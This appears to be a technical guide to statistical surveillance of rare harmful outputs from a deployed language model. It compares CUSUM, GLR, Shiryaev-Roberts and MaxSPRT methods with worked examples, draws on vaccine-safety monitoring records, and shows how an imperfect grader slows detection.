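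A large rise does more harm per day than a small one, so charts can be compared by the harm that occurs before the signal as well as by the delay in days. *GLR Control Charts for Monitoring Correlated Binary Processes*, a dissertation, compares them by the extra number of defectives, which is the number of events above the usual number that occur before the signal. In the running example, about 17 extra harmful outputs occur before the chart tuned to a doubling signals a 1.3-fold rise, 10 before it signals a doubling and 7 before it signals a tenfold rise. The corresponding figures are 15, 11 and 9 for the chart tuned to a 1.5-fold rise, and 38, 25 and 4 or 5 for the chart tuned to a tenfold rise.

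The simplest remedy is therefore to tune a single CUSUM to a modest target, between 1.5 and 2 times the baseline rate. More elaborate methods have to outperform this chart, which is harder than outperforming one with a badly chosen target.

### Running several CUSUMs together

The operator can run one CUSUM for each of several target rates and act on the first signal. Each chart adds false alarms, so the operator has to divide the total allowed false alarm rate among the charts. If three charts each average three years between false alarms, together they average at least about one year.

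With targets of 1.3, 2 and 10 times the baseline, this equal split detects a 1.3-fold rise in at most 69 days, a doubling in at most 12.5 days and a tenfold rise in at most 14 hours. Only the last of these limits is shorter than the corresponding delay for the single chart tuned to a doubling. The true delays are somewhat shorter than the limits, since any of the three charts may signal first. The charts also tend to give false alarms together, because one cluster of events raises all of them. The operator could estimate by simulation how often this happens and lower the thresholds accordingly.

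Splitting the false alarms unequally between the two charts makes more sense here. If the chart tuned to a doubling gives a false alarm every 400 days and the chart tuned to a tenfold rise gives one every 11 years, the pair detects a doubling about 5 hours later than the single chart and a tenfold rise at least 3 hours sooner. That prevents about one harmful output when the rise is large, which hardly justifies a second chart. A second chart is easier to justify when the operator wants very few false alarms, because tuning a single chart to one size of rise then adds more delay in detecting other sizes.

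### Fitting the size of the rise

A generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) chart has no fixed target rate. For every possible starting time of a rise, it estimates the rate that best fits the data since then and calculates how much more probable those data are at that rate than at the baseline rate.

Take a window that ends now and contains K events, where the baseline rate would give E on average. The best-fitting rise is K/E. With Poisson counts, the window's score is

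K ln(K/E) − (K − E)

if K is greater than E, and zero otherwise. With single interactions, let n be the number in the window and p̂ = K/n the observed rate. The Bernoulli score is

K ln(p̂/p0) + (n − K) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p0))

The chart plots the highest score of any window and signals when that score reaches the threshold. At very low rates, the two formulas give almost the same score for any window that contains many more interactions than events. Vaccine-safety groups also fit the rate this way, but they start every window at the product's launch.

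In the earlier sequence of 3, 2, 3, 2 and 3 events on successive days, the 13 events fall within about 4.5 days. The fitted rate is 13/4.5, or 2.9 times the baseline, and the GLR score is 5.3. The CUSUM tuned to a doubling gives the same events a score of 4.5 on the same logarithmic scale. A GLR score is never lower than the score for a fixed target, because it is the highest score over a range of rates that includes that target.

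Gomon, Nelissen and colleagues (2022), in *CGR-CUSUM*, developed a chart of this kind for monitoring hip replacements in Dutch hospitals. Their approximations give the average evidence that each failure adds. If the true rise is r, a fitted rate gains ln r + 1/r − 1 per failure, while a fixed target r1 gains

ln r1 − (r1 − 1)/r

After a tenfold rise, the log-likelihood ratio increases by an average of 1.40 per event if the rate is fitted and 0.59 if the chart targets a doubling. After a 1.3-fold rise, the average change is 0.03 with a fitted rate and −0.08 with the doubling target. Gomon and colleagues conclude from these formulas that a fitted rate leads to faster detection than a wrong target, but the formulas compare the two charts at the same threshold. The GLR chart, which fits the rate, needs a higher threshold to have the same false-alarm rate, because fitting the rate also raises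 the statistic for chance clusters.

### Why the fitted rate needs a cap

An unrestricted GLR chart of single interactions signals at every event if its threshold is below 11.5. The shortest window contains only that event, so the observed rate is 100%, or 100,000 times the baseline, and the score is ln(100,000), or 11.5.

Two events close together cause a similar problem. If they come one minute apart, the baseline rate would give only 0.0007 events in that window, so the fitted rise is 2,880-fold and the score is 13.9. With a threshold just above 11.5, any two events within about three minutes of each other would trigger a signal. Such pairs alone would account for most of the one false alarm a year that the operator accepts. By a rough calculation, a doubling of the rate would take nearly four weeks to detect.

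Setting an upper limit on the fitted rate solves this problem. With a limit of ten times the baseline, the two events one minute apart score 2 ln 10, or 4.6, and a single event scores 2.3. The threshold can then be lower, but not as low as the CUSUM's 4.5, because the statistic on a GLR chart that allows a tenfold rise is always at least as high as that of a CUSUM tuned to that rise. The next table gives the lowest threshold that could keep false alarms to one a year.

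| Largest rise the chart considers | Threshold must be at least |
|---|---|
| No limit | 11.5 |
| 10 times the baseline | 7.0 |
| 3 times | 5.5 |
| Fixed target of 2 times | 4.5 |

With the cap at ten, a GLR chart would take roughly 15 days to detect a doubling, much less than the 25 days for a CUSUM tuned to a tenfold rise but more than the 9.8 days for one tuned to a doubling. A cap is less necessary with daily counts because no window is shorter than a day, so two events on one day score only 0.39.

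A lower limit on the fitted rate can also keep a chart from responding to slow changes in the background. Ward, Dilillo and colleagues (2022) used one in *Poisson-FOCuS* to detect bursts of gamma rays from space, which last from a fraction of a second to a few minutes, while ignoring slower changes. They discard a window if its ratio of observed to expected events is at most (μ − 1)/ln μ, where μ is the smallest rise of interest. To ignore anything longer than a minute, they needed a limit of 1.015 times the background rate.

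In the running example, a floor of 1.5 discards windows with no more than 1.23 times the expected number of events. If the true baseline is 20% above the estimate, evidence of the discrepancy would accumulate over ever longer windows in a capped GLR chart without the floor, and the chart would probably signal after about a year even if the rate never changed. The floor prevents this build-up but slows detection of real rises below 1.5-fold.

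### How GLR charts did in comparisons

*A binomial GLR control chart for monitoring a proportion* (Huang, Reynolds and Wang, 2012) tested the GLR method on grouped items, using a moving window of recent samples. *GLR Charts for Monitoring Multiple Proportions* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2012) reports that this chart did at least as well as the p-chart, the binomial CUSUM and a set of binomial CUSUMs with different targets. The chart is also easier to design because it has only two settings.

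A moving window limits the computation, but it also limits how much evidence of a small rise can build up. In the running example, a 1.3-fold rise adds an average of about 0.04 a day to the score, or only about 1.2 over a 30-day window.

The dissertation *GLR Control Charts for Monitoring a Proportion* (2011) covers the binomial chart and a Bernoulli chart for items inspected one at a time. It evaluates the binomial charts in steady state. The Bernoulli chart has a constant cap on the fitted rise, without which its statistic can be undefined. It performed better overall than its rivals, especially for small rises. In the running example, its advantage for small rises would depend heavily on the rival, given the delays of 9.8 and 25 days for a doubling. For correlated outcomes, *GLR Control Charts for Monitoring Correlated Binary Processes* reports that a chart with a large cap performs well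 over a wide range of rises. With the best cap, the chart also let through fewer extra defectives than the best CUSUM for such data.

Lee and colleagues propose a multinomial chart for changes whose kind and size are both uncertain. They classed items as good, fair or bad, with baseline shares of 65%, 25% and 10%, and simulated 100,000 runs for each case. They compared the chart with a single CUSUM for all three categories and a set of three Bernoulli CUSUMs, both tuned to a rise in fair and bad items. All the charts averaged about 280 items between false alarms.

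| Change | GLR chart | One CUSUM for all categories | Three Bernoulli CUSUMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected: fair items rise to 30%, bad to 25% | 33 items | 22 items | 27 items |
| Unexpected: fair items fall to 10%, bad rise to 18% | 44 items | 104 items | 74 items |

The GLR chart took about 50% longer than the single CUSUM to detect the expected change and less than half as long to detect the unexpected one. For a language model, the unexpected change would be like a fall in mildly harmful outputs that hides a rise in severe ones.

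Lee and colleagues also tested rarer categories, with 0.5% of items fair and 0.1% bad, and found the GLR chart better overall, even for changes in the expected direction. But their charts averaged 500 items between false alarms, and 500 items contain an average of only three fair or bad ones. The operator in the running example waits for 365 events between false alarms, so the result may not apply there.

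### Computing the GLR quickly

A CUSUM stores one number, while a GLR chart seems to require storing the whole record. After a year in the running example, a rise could have started at any of 36.5 million interactions, and a naive program would check every possible starting point after each new interaction.

For rare events, most of this work is unnecessary. The score can reach a new high only when an event occurs, as Gomon and colleagues note for their chart. The best window always begins with an event, because dropping harmless interactions from its start raises the score. After a year at the baseline rate, the program has about 365 starting points to check once a day, which takes a computer almost no time. Speed becomes a concern when events are common or the operator runs thousands of charts.

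The FOCuS (Functional Online CUSUM) algorithms remove most of the remaining work without changing the result. They follow the CUSUM score for all target rates at once and discard any starting point that can no longer give the highest score at any rate. Suppose one possible rise began ten days ago and another four days ago. The six days between the two starting points had 15 events, or 2.5 a day, and the last four days had 8, or 2 a day. For any target rate at which the shorter window contains evidence of a rise, adding the busier six days makes the evidence stronger. Future events add equally to both windows, so the program can permanently discard the later starting point.

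Pruning requires only this comparison of average rates. A program checks the starting points from the most recent backward and stops as soon as it finds one worth keeping. Each starting point enters the list once and leaves at most once, so the average computation for pruning per time step stays constant however long the record gets. Ward and colleagues proved that after T time steps the list contains between (ln T)/2 and (ln T + 1)/2 starting points on average. They also gave a version that updates at each event, which would keep about three starting points after 365 events.

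*Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) introduced the original algorithm, for normally distributed measurements. In *A Constant-per-Iteration Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection*, Ward, Romano and colleagues (2023) showed that pruning keeps the same starting points for Poisson and binomial data, and only the formula for the score differs. They also stored earlier results so that the program seldom recomputes the score for every remaining starting point. In their tests, the total computation per observation was constant on average.

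Poisson-FOCuS needed this speed to run on small satellites with little computing power. A detector there records about 2,000 background photons a second, compared with one harmful output a day in the running example. Existing software counted photons over windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more time steps, which can miss a burst of an intermediate length. Poisson-FOCuS covers every length with less than half the computation. When Ward and colleagues ran it on eight days of records from the Fermi space telescope, it detected all six gamma-ray bursts that the telescope's own software had flagged. It also detected two events that the software had not flagged, one from a catalog of likely bursts and one of uncertain origin.

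A GLR chart, which searches every window length, improves less on a CUSUM than on a few fixed windows. In Fermi's first four years, 135 of its 953 detected bursts triggered the software only on timescales that an older telescope had not checked. A CUSUM already covers all window lengths for one target rate, and Ward and colleagues prove that a suitably tuned CUSUM detects everything that a fixed window detects.

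*focus and focus-cpt* (Romano, Ward and colleagues, 2026) provides free R and Python packages that compute the exact GLR for Poisson, binomial and several other kinds of data. The packages have an option to detect only rises, and they work with a known or unknown baseline. The operator has to choose the threshold, preferably by simulating the chart at the baseline rate.

### Letting the target follow the data

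An adaptive CUSUM keeps the usual running total but updates its target rate as data arrive. Before scoring each new gap between events, the program estimates the current rate from earlier gaps, usually giving more weight to recent ones. It limits the estimate to a sensible range, such as 1.3 to 10 times the baseline, and uses the result as the target. It then scores the new gap and adds the score to the total.

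The score is still a proper log-likelihood ratio because the program sets the target before it reads the gap. A GLR chart uses the same data to estimate the rate and to test it, which is partly why it needs a higher threshold.

The weak point of an adaptive chart is its estimate of the current rate. With ten events, the estimate's standard error is about 32%, and a CUSUM tuned to a doubling needs only 20 events to signal. Suppose the rate has doubled but the estimate is four times the baseline. Each event and the gap before it then change the total by an average of ln 4 − 3/2, or −0.11, so the total tends to fall even though the rate has risen. With the correct target of twice the baseline, the average change would be +0.19.

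Parakulum and Li (2025), in *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data*, used an adaptive chart for pairs of related waiting times, such as the failure times of two components on one circuit board. They converted the waiting times so that, at the baseline rate, all the converted values are independent and follow the same exponential distribution. The chart can then update when the first component fails, without waiting for the second. It substantially outperformed an earlier chart that tested each observation separately, but almost any chart that accumulates evidence would do so after a moderate change. The comparison therefore does not show whether adapting the target was better than fixing it.

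### Adding up the possibilities

GLR charts pick the best starting time and the best rate. The Shiryaev-Roberts scheme instead adds up the evidence for all starting times, and Ron Kenett and Moshe Pollak applied it to rare events in 1983. Let L be the likelihood ratio of the latest interaction. When the target is a doubling, L is 2 for an event and 0.99999 for any other interaction. The chart plots

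R(t) = (1 + R(t − 1)) L, starting from R(0) = 0

and signals when R reaches a threshold A. Without any events, R levels off at 100,000, and each event doubles it.

The threshold A can be chosen without simulation. At the baseline rate, the average of L is 1, so R grows by 1 per interaction on average. The average value of R at a false alarm therefore equals the average number of interactions up to that alarm. R is at least A when the chart gives an alarm, so the average number of interactions between false alarms is at least A. In the running example, a threshold of 36.5 million guarantees an average of at least 365 days between false alarms.

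The event that triggers an alarm usually pushes R well past the threshold, so the true average time between false alarms is about 460 days. If the rate doubles just as the chart starts, the chart takes about 11.6 days to detect it. Lowering the threshold to 29 million shortens the time between false alarms to 365 days and the detection delay to 11 days. The CUSUM is still faster, at 9.8 days, as it must be for a rise that begins when the chart is at zero.

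To detect a rise of unknown size, the operator can run one Shiryaev-Roberts total for each of several target rates and plot their weighted average, with weights that add up to 1. Like each total, this weighted average grows by 1 per interaction at the baseline rate, so the same threshold gives the same guarantee. With equal weights on targets of 1.3, 2 and 10 times the baseline, the chart signals no later than when one of the three totals reaches three times the threshold, so the average delay in detecting a doubling is at most about 14 days. Three CUSUMs with equal shares have a similar delay, but they require the operator to work out how their false alarms overlap.

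### Guarantees under weaker assumptions

Jaehyeok Shin, Aaditya Ramdas and Alessandro Rinaldo extended this argument with what they call e-detectors. The guarantee holds as long as L is nonnegative and, when nothing is wrong, has an average of at most 1 given everything that happened before. L does not have to be a likelihood ratio from a correct model, so the operator can monitor data for which no full model exists, such as harm scores between 0 and 1 with a known upper limit on their mean.

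For binary data, the ordinary likelihood ratio meets this condition whenever the probability of an event, given the past, is at most p0. The interactions don't have to be independent, and their risks may vary as long as none exceeds p0. The guarantee for the 36.5 million threshold still holds in all these cases.

The delay depends on how the chart combines the evidence for the different starting times. If it adds the evidence up, the delay for a doubling is the 11.6 days above, less than two days longer than the CUSUM's. If it takes only the largest value, as a CUSUM does, the same guarantee requires the limiting formula's threshold of 17.4, and the delay is the 43 days described earlier. The difference is so large because neighboring starting times have nearly the same evidence, and the sum counts all 100,000 of them in a day while the maximum counts only one. The sum is the better choice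 for an operator who wants the guarantee.

When the true risk is usually well below the limit, the chart gives fewer false alarms than the guarantee allows and detects rises more slowly. The guarantee doesn't cover bursts, because after a user finds a prompt that works, the chance of another event is above p0 for a while, even if the long-run rate is still at the baseline. Raising the assumed limit from 1 event a day to 1.14, the upper confidence limit in the earlier example, allows for some error in the baseline estimate but not for ten events from one user in an hour.

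## Testing a new release or product over a limited period

A new model may produce more harmful outputs than its predecessor from its first day in service. Unlike someone monitoring an established model indefinitely, an operator testing a new one knows when any increase would have begun and can plan when to stop. The operator can therefore limit the probability of a false alarm over the whole period, for example to 5%. Health agencies monitor new vaccines this way too, since clinical trials are usually too small to reveal rare side effects.

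### Wald's test and its fixed target

The oldest method for this task is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. It adds up the same log-likelihood ratios as a CUSUM but never resets the total to zero. If the baseline rate would have given m events by now, c events have occurred, and the target is r times the baseline, the total is

c ln r − (r − 1) m

The test ends when the total reaches either an upper boundary, which signals a rise in the adverse event rate, or a lower boundary, which indicates no rise. For a 5% chance of each kind of error, Wald's approximate boundaries are 2.94 and −2.94.

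The weak point is the choice of r. Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues (2007), in *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events*, warned that a poor choice can delay or prevent a signal even when the risk has increased. Suppose the operator in the running example sets r to 10 and the true rate has doubled from one event a day to two. The test compares only the rates of one and ten events a day, and data from a rate of two usually fit one better than ten. Each event adds 2.30 to the total and each day subtracts 9, so the total falls by an average of 4.4 a day. The test then has an 89% chance of wrongly finding no increase, usually within a day.

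### The maximized test

Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which removes the fixed target, and described it in full in 2011. They designed it for the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD), a network of US health-care organizations that works with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

The Poisson version uses whatever value of r makes Wald's total highest. The slope of the total with respect to r is c/r − m, so the best value is c/m, the observed number of events divided by the expected number. Substituting it gives the test statistic

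m − c + c ln(c/m)

if c is greater than m, and zero otherwise. This is the score that a GLR chart gives to a single window, the one that starts at launch. The test signals when the statistic reaches a critical value, and it ends without a signal when m reaches a planned limit T. There is no lower boundary.

The critical value depends on T because a false alarm has more opportunities to occur over a longer period. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, tabulated exact critical values for a total false-alarm probability of 5%, along with the test's chance of detecting rises of various sizes. The next table shows some of their results. The detection times are averages over only the runs that end in a signal, so short plans appear to detect rises quickly.

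| Planned length, in expected events | Critical value | Chance of detecting a 1.5-fold rise | Chance of detecting a doubling | Average expected events before a doubling is detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.85 | 11% | 19% | 0.35 |
| 10 | 3.47 | 28% | 69% | 4.1 |
| 20 | 3.63 | 45% | 92% | 7.0 |
| 50 | 3.82 | 80% | nearly 100% | 8.9 |
| 100 | 3.95 | 98% | nearly 100% | 9.3 |

In the running example, one event is expected per day. If the event rate rises 1.5-fold, extending the plan from 50 days to 100 raises the chance of detection from 80% to 98%. If the rate doubles, the extension delays detection by less than half a day. Kulldorff and Silva argue that a longer plan is usually worthwhile in safety monitoring, because running an existing system for a few more months costs little. But in a clinical trial, every extra patient is expensive.

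The same table covers rarer events. With a baseline rate of 1 in a million, ten events are expected in 100 days of traffic, and the chance of detecting a doubling of the rate is 69%. With a baseline of 1 in 10 million, one event is expected and the chance drops to 19%, but a tenfold rise would still be detected 99% of the time, after 22 days on average.

For a small worked case, Lieu and colleagues monitored a new meningococcal vaccine for thrombocytopenia, a shortage of blood platelets. Their limit was one expected case. The first case came in week 12, when only about 0.08 had been expected, and the statistic rose to 1.58. It then fell as the expected number grew without further cases. By week 106 there had been two cases against 0.73 expected, which gives

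0.73 − 2 + 2 ln(2/0.73) = 0.75

This is far below the critical value of about 2.86. If both cases had occurred by week 12, the statistic would have been 4.45 and the test would have signaled.

With a 100-day plan in the running example, the test signals if there are 10 events in the first 3.5 days, 20 in the first 9.9 days or 130 by day 100. A single test on day 100 would need only 118 events for the same 5% limit. The threshold here is 12 events higher because the test can also stop early. A model whose true rate is 1.2 times the baseline produces about 120 events in 100 days and will usually pass, so finishing the test without a signal does not rule out a small rise.

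### Comparing two groups side by side

The Poisson version relies on a baseline from past data. The binomial version compares the new product with a group observed at the same time. If the groups are equally large and equally at risk, each event is as likely to come from one as from the other. With a events in the new group and b in the comparison group, the statistic is

a ln(2a/(a + b)) + b ln(2b/(a + b))

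if a is greater than b, and zero otherwise. (The second term is zero when b is zero.)

Lieu and colleagues matched each vaccination to a routine medical visit at which the patient did not receive the vaccine. For facial paralysis, they set a limit of 15 cases in the two groups combined, which gave a critical value of 2.89. The first two cases were in the vaccinated group, so the statistic was 2 ln 2, or 1.39. A third case in that group raised it to 2.08. The fourth case was in the comparison group and lowered it to 0.52. If the fourth and fifth cases had also been in the vaccinated group, the statistic would have reached 3.47, enough for a signal.

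An operator can do something similar by sending half the traffic, chosen at random, to the new model and half to the old one. Any change in users or prompts then affects both models, and the operator needs no historical baseline. But this takes much longer than comparing the new model with a known baseline. Suppose the new model's event rate is double the old one's and each model handles 50,000 interactions a day. Together they produce 1.5 events a day, two-thirds of them from the new model, and the evidence grows by about 0.085 a day. If the new model handles all the traffic and the baseline is known, the evidence grows by 0.386 a day, more than four times as fast.

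### Requiring a minimum number of events

With the 100-day plan, a single harmful output in the first ten minutes after launch would trigger a signal. Few operators would want to withdraw a model on that evidence. To avoid this problem, vaccine-safety groups sometimes ignored signals based on fewer than two or three events, but they did not adjust the critical value, so the true false-alarm probability was below 5%.

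Kulldorff and Silva recalculated the critical values for tests that cannot signal until a minimum number of events have occurred. Ruling out the earliest false alarms lets the test use a lower critical value afterwards. The table gives their results for the 100-day plan, converted to the running example's days and hours.

| Minimum events | Critical value | 1.5-fold rise | Doubling | Tenfold rise |
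|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.95 | 29.9 days | 9.3 days | 7 hours |
| 3 | 3.71 | 28.5 days | 8.9 days | 8 hours |
| 6 | 3.52 | 27.6 days | 8.7 days | 14 hours |
| 10 | 3.36 | 27.0 days | 8.9 days | 24 hours |

The recommended minimum is three to six events, or four if a single number is needed. With a minimum of four, the critical value is 3.64. Twenty events in the first ten days give a score of 3.86, which would trigger a signal under this rule but not under the original one. The gain in speed is small, but the rule has almost no drawback and also spares the operator some awkward decisions on launch day.

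### How often to test

The critical values above are for continuous testing. Group-sequential methods instead allow a fixed number of tests, each after a planned amount of data. Fewer tests mean fewer chances of a false alarm, so the critical value can be lower. If the operator tests weekly but uses the continuous value, the false-alarm probability will be below 5% and the tests will miss some real rises that the lower value would detect. The free R package described in *Sequential-package* computes exact critical values for either schedule, or for a large first batch followed by continuous testing.

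Silva and Kulldorff compared the two approaches and concluded that safety monitors should obtain data as often as possible and test whenever new data arrive. In the running example, weekly testing could not produce a signal before day 7. By then, a model whose rate of harmful outputs had risen tenfold would have produced about 70 of them.

Sometimes the delay is unavoidable, for example because the grader is not ready on launch day. The operator should then include the events from before the first test and use a critical value calculated for a late start. For a three-day delay in a 100-day plan, that value is 3.39. Kulldorff and Silva found no reason to delay on purpose, since requiring a minimum number of events brings the same benefits without a delay.

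The data may also change after a test. According to *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (2026), events discovered late can be added at the next test without raising the total false-alarm probability. Events that turn out not to be real are harder to handle because they may already have contributed to a signal. The paper adjusts for them within an alpha-spending plan, a schedule of how much of the permitted false-alarm probability the tests may use by each date.

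### When the baseline is uncertain

The Poisson test treats the expected count as exact, so an error in that count can raise the chance of a false alarm above 5%. If the estimated baseline is a third too low, an unchanged model appears to have 1.5 times the expected rate. The chance of a false alarm is then 98%, the same as the chance of detecting a real rise of that size in the first table.

Li and Kulldorff (2010), in *A conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test for pharmacovigilance*, addressed this with a version that treats the historical count as random too. Given the total number of events before and after launch, an unchanged rate would divide them in proportion to the number of interactions in each period. The test measures how far the actual division departs from this one. With c events after launch where the proportional share is e, and c0 before launch where it is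 e0, the statistic is

c ln(c/e) + c0 ln(c0/e0)

if c is greater than e, and zero otherwise.

As with the earlier methods that need no known baseline, a cluster of events scores lower when the record before it is short. The 20 events in ten days score 3.86 with a known baseline, but 2.55 when the baseline is estimated from 25 events in 25 days. The conditional test has its own critical values.

This corrects only for a small historical sample. If the users or the grader have changed since the baseline period, a larger sample doesn't remove the resulting bias. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2023) combines MaxSPRT with empirical calibration, which estimates the size of such biases from comparisons where no real effect is expected.

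### What happened with vaccines

The VSD's experience suggests that biased comparisons cause more false signals than chance does. Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011), in *Active surveillance for adverse events*, reviewed three years of monitoring in a population of 9.2 million. The VSD had followed five to seven outcomes for each of five vaccines and obtained ten signals, of which nine were spurious and one led to a change in national policy.

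With 25 to 35 tests and a 5% false-alarm probability for each, chance would produce one or two false signals. Yih and colleagues also attributed false signals to imprecise background rates, changes in diagnosis or coding, unsuitable comparison groups and errors in medical records. The VSD had this problem when it first tried the method. Davis recalled in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (2013) that an older whooping-cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its gentler replacement, although earlier studies had led the team to expect the opposite. Recorded seizure rates had been rising, probably because the health plans were collecting more data.

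The confirmed signal concerned a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Klein, Fireman and colleagues (2010) report in *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* that weekly MaxSPRT monitoring detected an excess of seizures after about 43,000 doses. Fever-related seizures seven to ten days after vaccination were about twice as common as when children received the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection. In February 2008 the VSD team reported this to the government's vaccine advisers, who then dropped their preference for the combined vaccine.

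The team kept collecting data and compared 83,107 recipients of the combined vaccine with 376,354 children who received separate injections. The relative risk of seizure was 1.98 (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73), with one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses. Reviewers confirmed that 87% of the seizures they could check were fever-related. The evidence is convincing because the excess persisted in the larger dataset and appeared when the researchers compared different periods after vaccination in the same children.

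In January 2023, the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD) had a signal for stroke after Pfizer's updated COVID-19 booster in people aged 65 and over. By then, the VSD was comparing recently vaccinated people with similar people vaccinated a few weeks earlier, instead of relying on historical rates. *COVID-19 mRNA bivalent booster vaccine safety* (Shimabukuro and Klein, 2023) reported 130 strokes in this age group in the first three weeks after the booster, compared with 92 in the following three weeks. The adjusted rate ratio was 1.47, and the signal had lasted for seven weeks.

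Further analysis showed that much of the apparent rise came from an unusually low stroke rate in the comparison period. The rate in the first three weeks after the booster was only 1.07 times that of people who had not had it, while the rate in the next three weeks, the comparison period, was 0.76 times theirs. By April the ratio between the two periods had fallen to 1.26, and Shimabukuro (2023), in *mRNA COVID-19 bivalent booster vaccine safety update*, reported no signal in the last ten weekly analyses.

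Xu, Sy and colleagues (2024), in *Ischemic Stroke After Bivalent COVID-19 Vaccination*, then compared different periods for the same patients, using 4,933 strokes in a California health system. Strokes were no more common in the three weeks after the Pfizer booster than at other times, with a relative incidence of 0.90. They found a possible increase over six weeks in people under 65 who had a flu vaccine on the same day, but it was no longer statistically significant after they checked the medical records. Su (2025), in *Vaccine safety signal detection and evaluation*, reported that the VSD had another stroke signal in 2023–24, which follow-up studies also did not confirm, and none in 2024–25.

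This kind of monitoring is still used. *Near real-time surveillance and tree-based data mining to assess the safety* (2025) describes how the VSD followed 436,823 recipients of vaccines against RSV, a respiratory virus, and tested 12 outcomes every two weeks. One outcome, a bleeding disorder, produced a signal for one of the vaccines, but the association disappeared after a review of medical records. MaxSPRT itself is also used outside the United States, as in the monthly tests described in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (2026).

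An operator who tests many categories of harmful output should expect something similar. With 20 independent categories and a 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm per release is 64%, even if every baseline is correct.

### MaxSPRT or a CUSUM for a model release

The running example's CUSUM has about a 23% chance of a false alarm in the 100 days after a release. To make the comparison fair, every method in the next table has a 5% chance of a false alarm over those 100 days. Both CUSUMs are tuned to detect a doubling of the event rate. One starts at zero and has a threshold of 8.8, and the other has a threshold of 9.9 and starts at half that value. The MaxSPRT doesn't require a minimum number of events before it can signal. Its delays for later rises and all the CUSUM figures are approximate, and the CUSUM averages include runs that continue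 past day 100.

| Rise | MaxSPRT | CUSUM from zero | CUSUM with a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold, from launch | 30 days | 46 days | 41 days |
| Doubling, from launch | 9.3 days | 14 days | 9.4 days |
| Tenfold, from launch | 7 hours | 25 hours | 15 hours |
| Doubling after 30 days at baseline | 22 days | 13 days | 15 days |
| Doubling after 60 days at baseline | 28 days | 13 days | 15 days |

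If a problem is present from launch, MaxSPRT detects a rise of any size at least as quickly as the CUSUMs. It tests only one starting time, so it can use a lower threshold, and it doesn't depend on guessing the size of the rise. Giving the CUSUMs a head start removes almost all of MaxSPRT's advantage when the rate doubles, but not when the rise is much smaller or larger.

If the rate rises some time after launch, for instance because the system prompt changed, the CUSUM detects the increase sooner than MaxSPRT. MaxSPRT has no reset, so it averages the new events with all the earlier days at the normal rate. If the rate doubles after 60 days, MaxSPRT also has roughly a one in six chance of ending without a signal.

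A low rate at the start makes this worse. Suppose the new model produces one harmful output every two days for 50 days, and then two a day. By day 100 it will have produced about 125, five short of the 130 needed for a signal, even though its rate has been twice the baseline for seven weeks. A CUSUM would usually have signaled within about two weeks of the rise.

MaxSPRT also stops on day 100, while a CUSUM can run for as long as the model is in service, though it will eventually give a false alarm if it runs long enough.

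The operator can use both methods, running MaxSPRT with a minimum of four events for the first 100 days and a CUSUM from launch onwards. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in those 100 days, the combined chance is at most 10%. Allowing each method 2.5% would keep the total to 5% but would slow detection slightly.

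## Correcting for a detector that makes mistakes

The delays calculated so far assume that the grader is always right. In practice, the grader of 100,000 interactions a day is a language model or a smaller classifier, and it misses some true events and flags some harmless interactions. Its sensitivity is the share of true events it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless interactions it leaves unflagged. When events are rare, false flags far outnumber true ones even if specificity is only slightly below 100%.

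### From the true rate to the flagged rate

A flag comes either from a true event that the detector catches or from a harmless interaction that it wrongly flags. If p is the true event rate, the flagged rate is

p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the detector in the running example has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.999. At the baseline rate, it flags an average of 0.9 true events and 100 harmless interactions a day, for a total of 100.9. If the true rate doubles, the total rises to 101.8. The operator has to notice an increase of 0.9 flags a day in a count with a standard deviation of about 10.

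When violations are rare, false positives can distort the measured rate far more than missed violations do. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. They point out that missing 10% of violations lowers the measured rate by at most 10%, while false positives can multiply it. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the LLM grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all flags are false. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to minimize false positives while keeping sensitivity acceptable.

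### How much evidence false flags destroy

The average log-likelihood ratio per interaction after the rate has risen measures how fast evidence accumulates. Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and according to Xie and colleagues it governs the trade-off between delay and false alarms. With μ0 flags a day before the rise and μ1 after it, the evidence per day is

μ1 ln(μ1/μ0) − (μ1 − μ0)

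When the rate rises from one event a day to two, a perfect detector gives a divergence of 0.386 a day. The imperfect detector gives 0.0040, so it needs 97 times as much data to collect the same evidence. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) restates Lorden's limit in terms of this divergence. When false alarms are very rare, no method can have a worst-case delay shorter than the logarithm of the average run length divided by the divergence.

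The table gives results for other specificities, with sensitivity fixed at 0.9. The last column is for a CUSUM of raw flags that starts at zero and gives a false alarm every 365 days. That column uses the corrected run-length formulas given earlier.

| Specificity | False flags a day | Share of flags that are true | Data needed, relative to a perfect detector | Average time to detect a doubling |
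|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.09% | 980 times | 263 days |
| 0.999 | 100 | 0.9% | 97 times | 149 days |
| 0.9999 | 10 | 8% | 11 times | 52 days |
| 0.99999 | 1 | 47% | 2.1 times | 17 days |
| 0.999999 | 0.1 | 90% | 1.2 times | 11 days |

The delay at a specificity of 0.999 is only 15 times the perfect detector's 9.8 days, because the chart signals on much weaker evidence. It signals every 149 days if the rate has doubled and every 365 days if the rate hasn't changed, so a signal does little to show that the rate has doubled. With the perfect detector's threshold of 4.54 on the log-likelihood scale, the chart would give a false alarm about every 60 years and take 2.4 years to detect a doubling.

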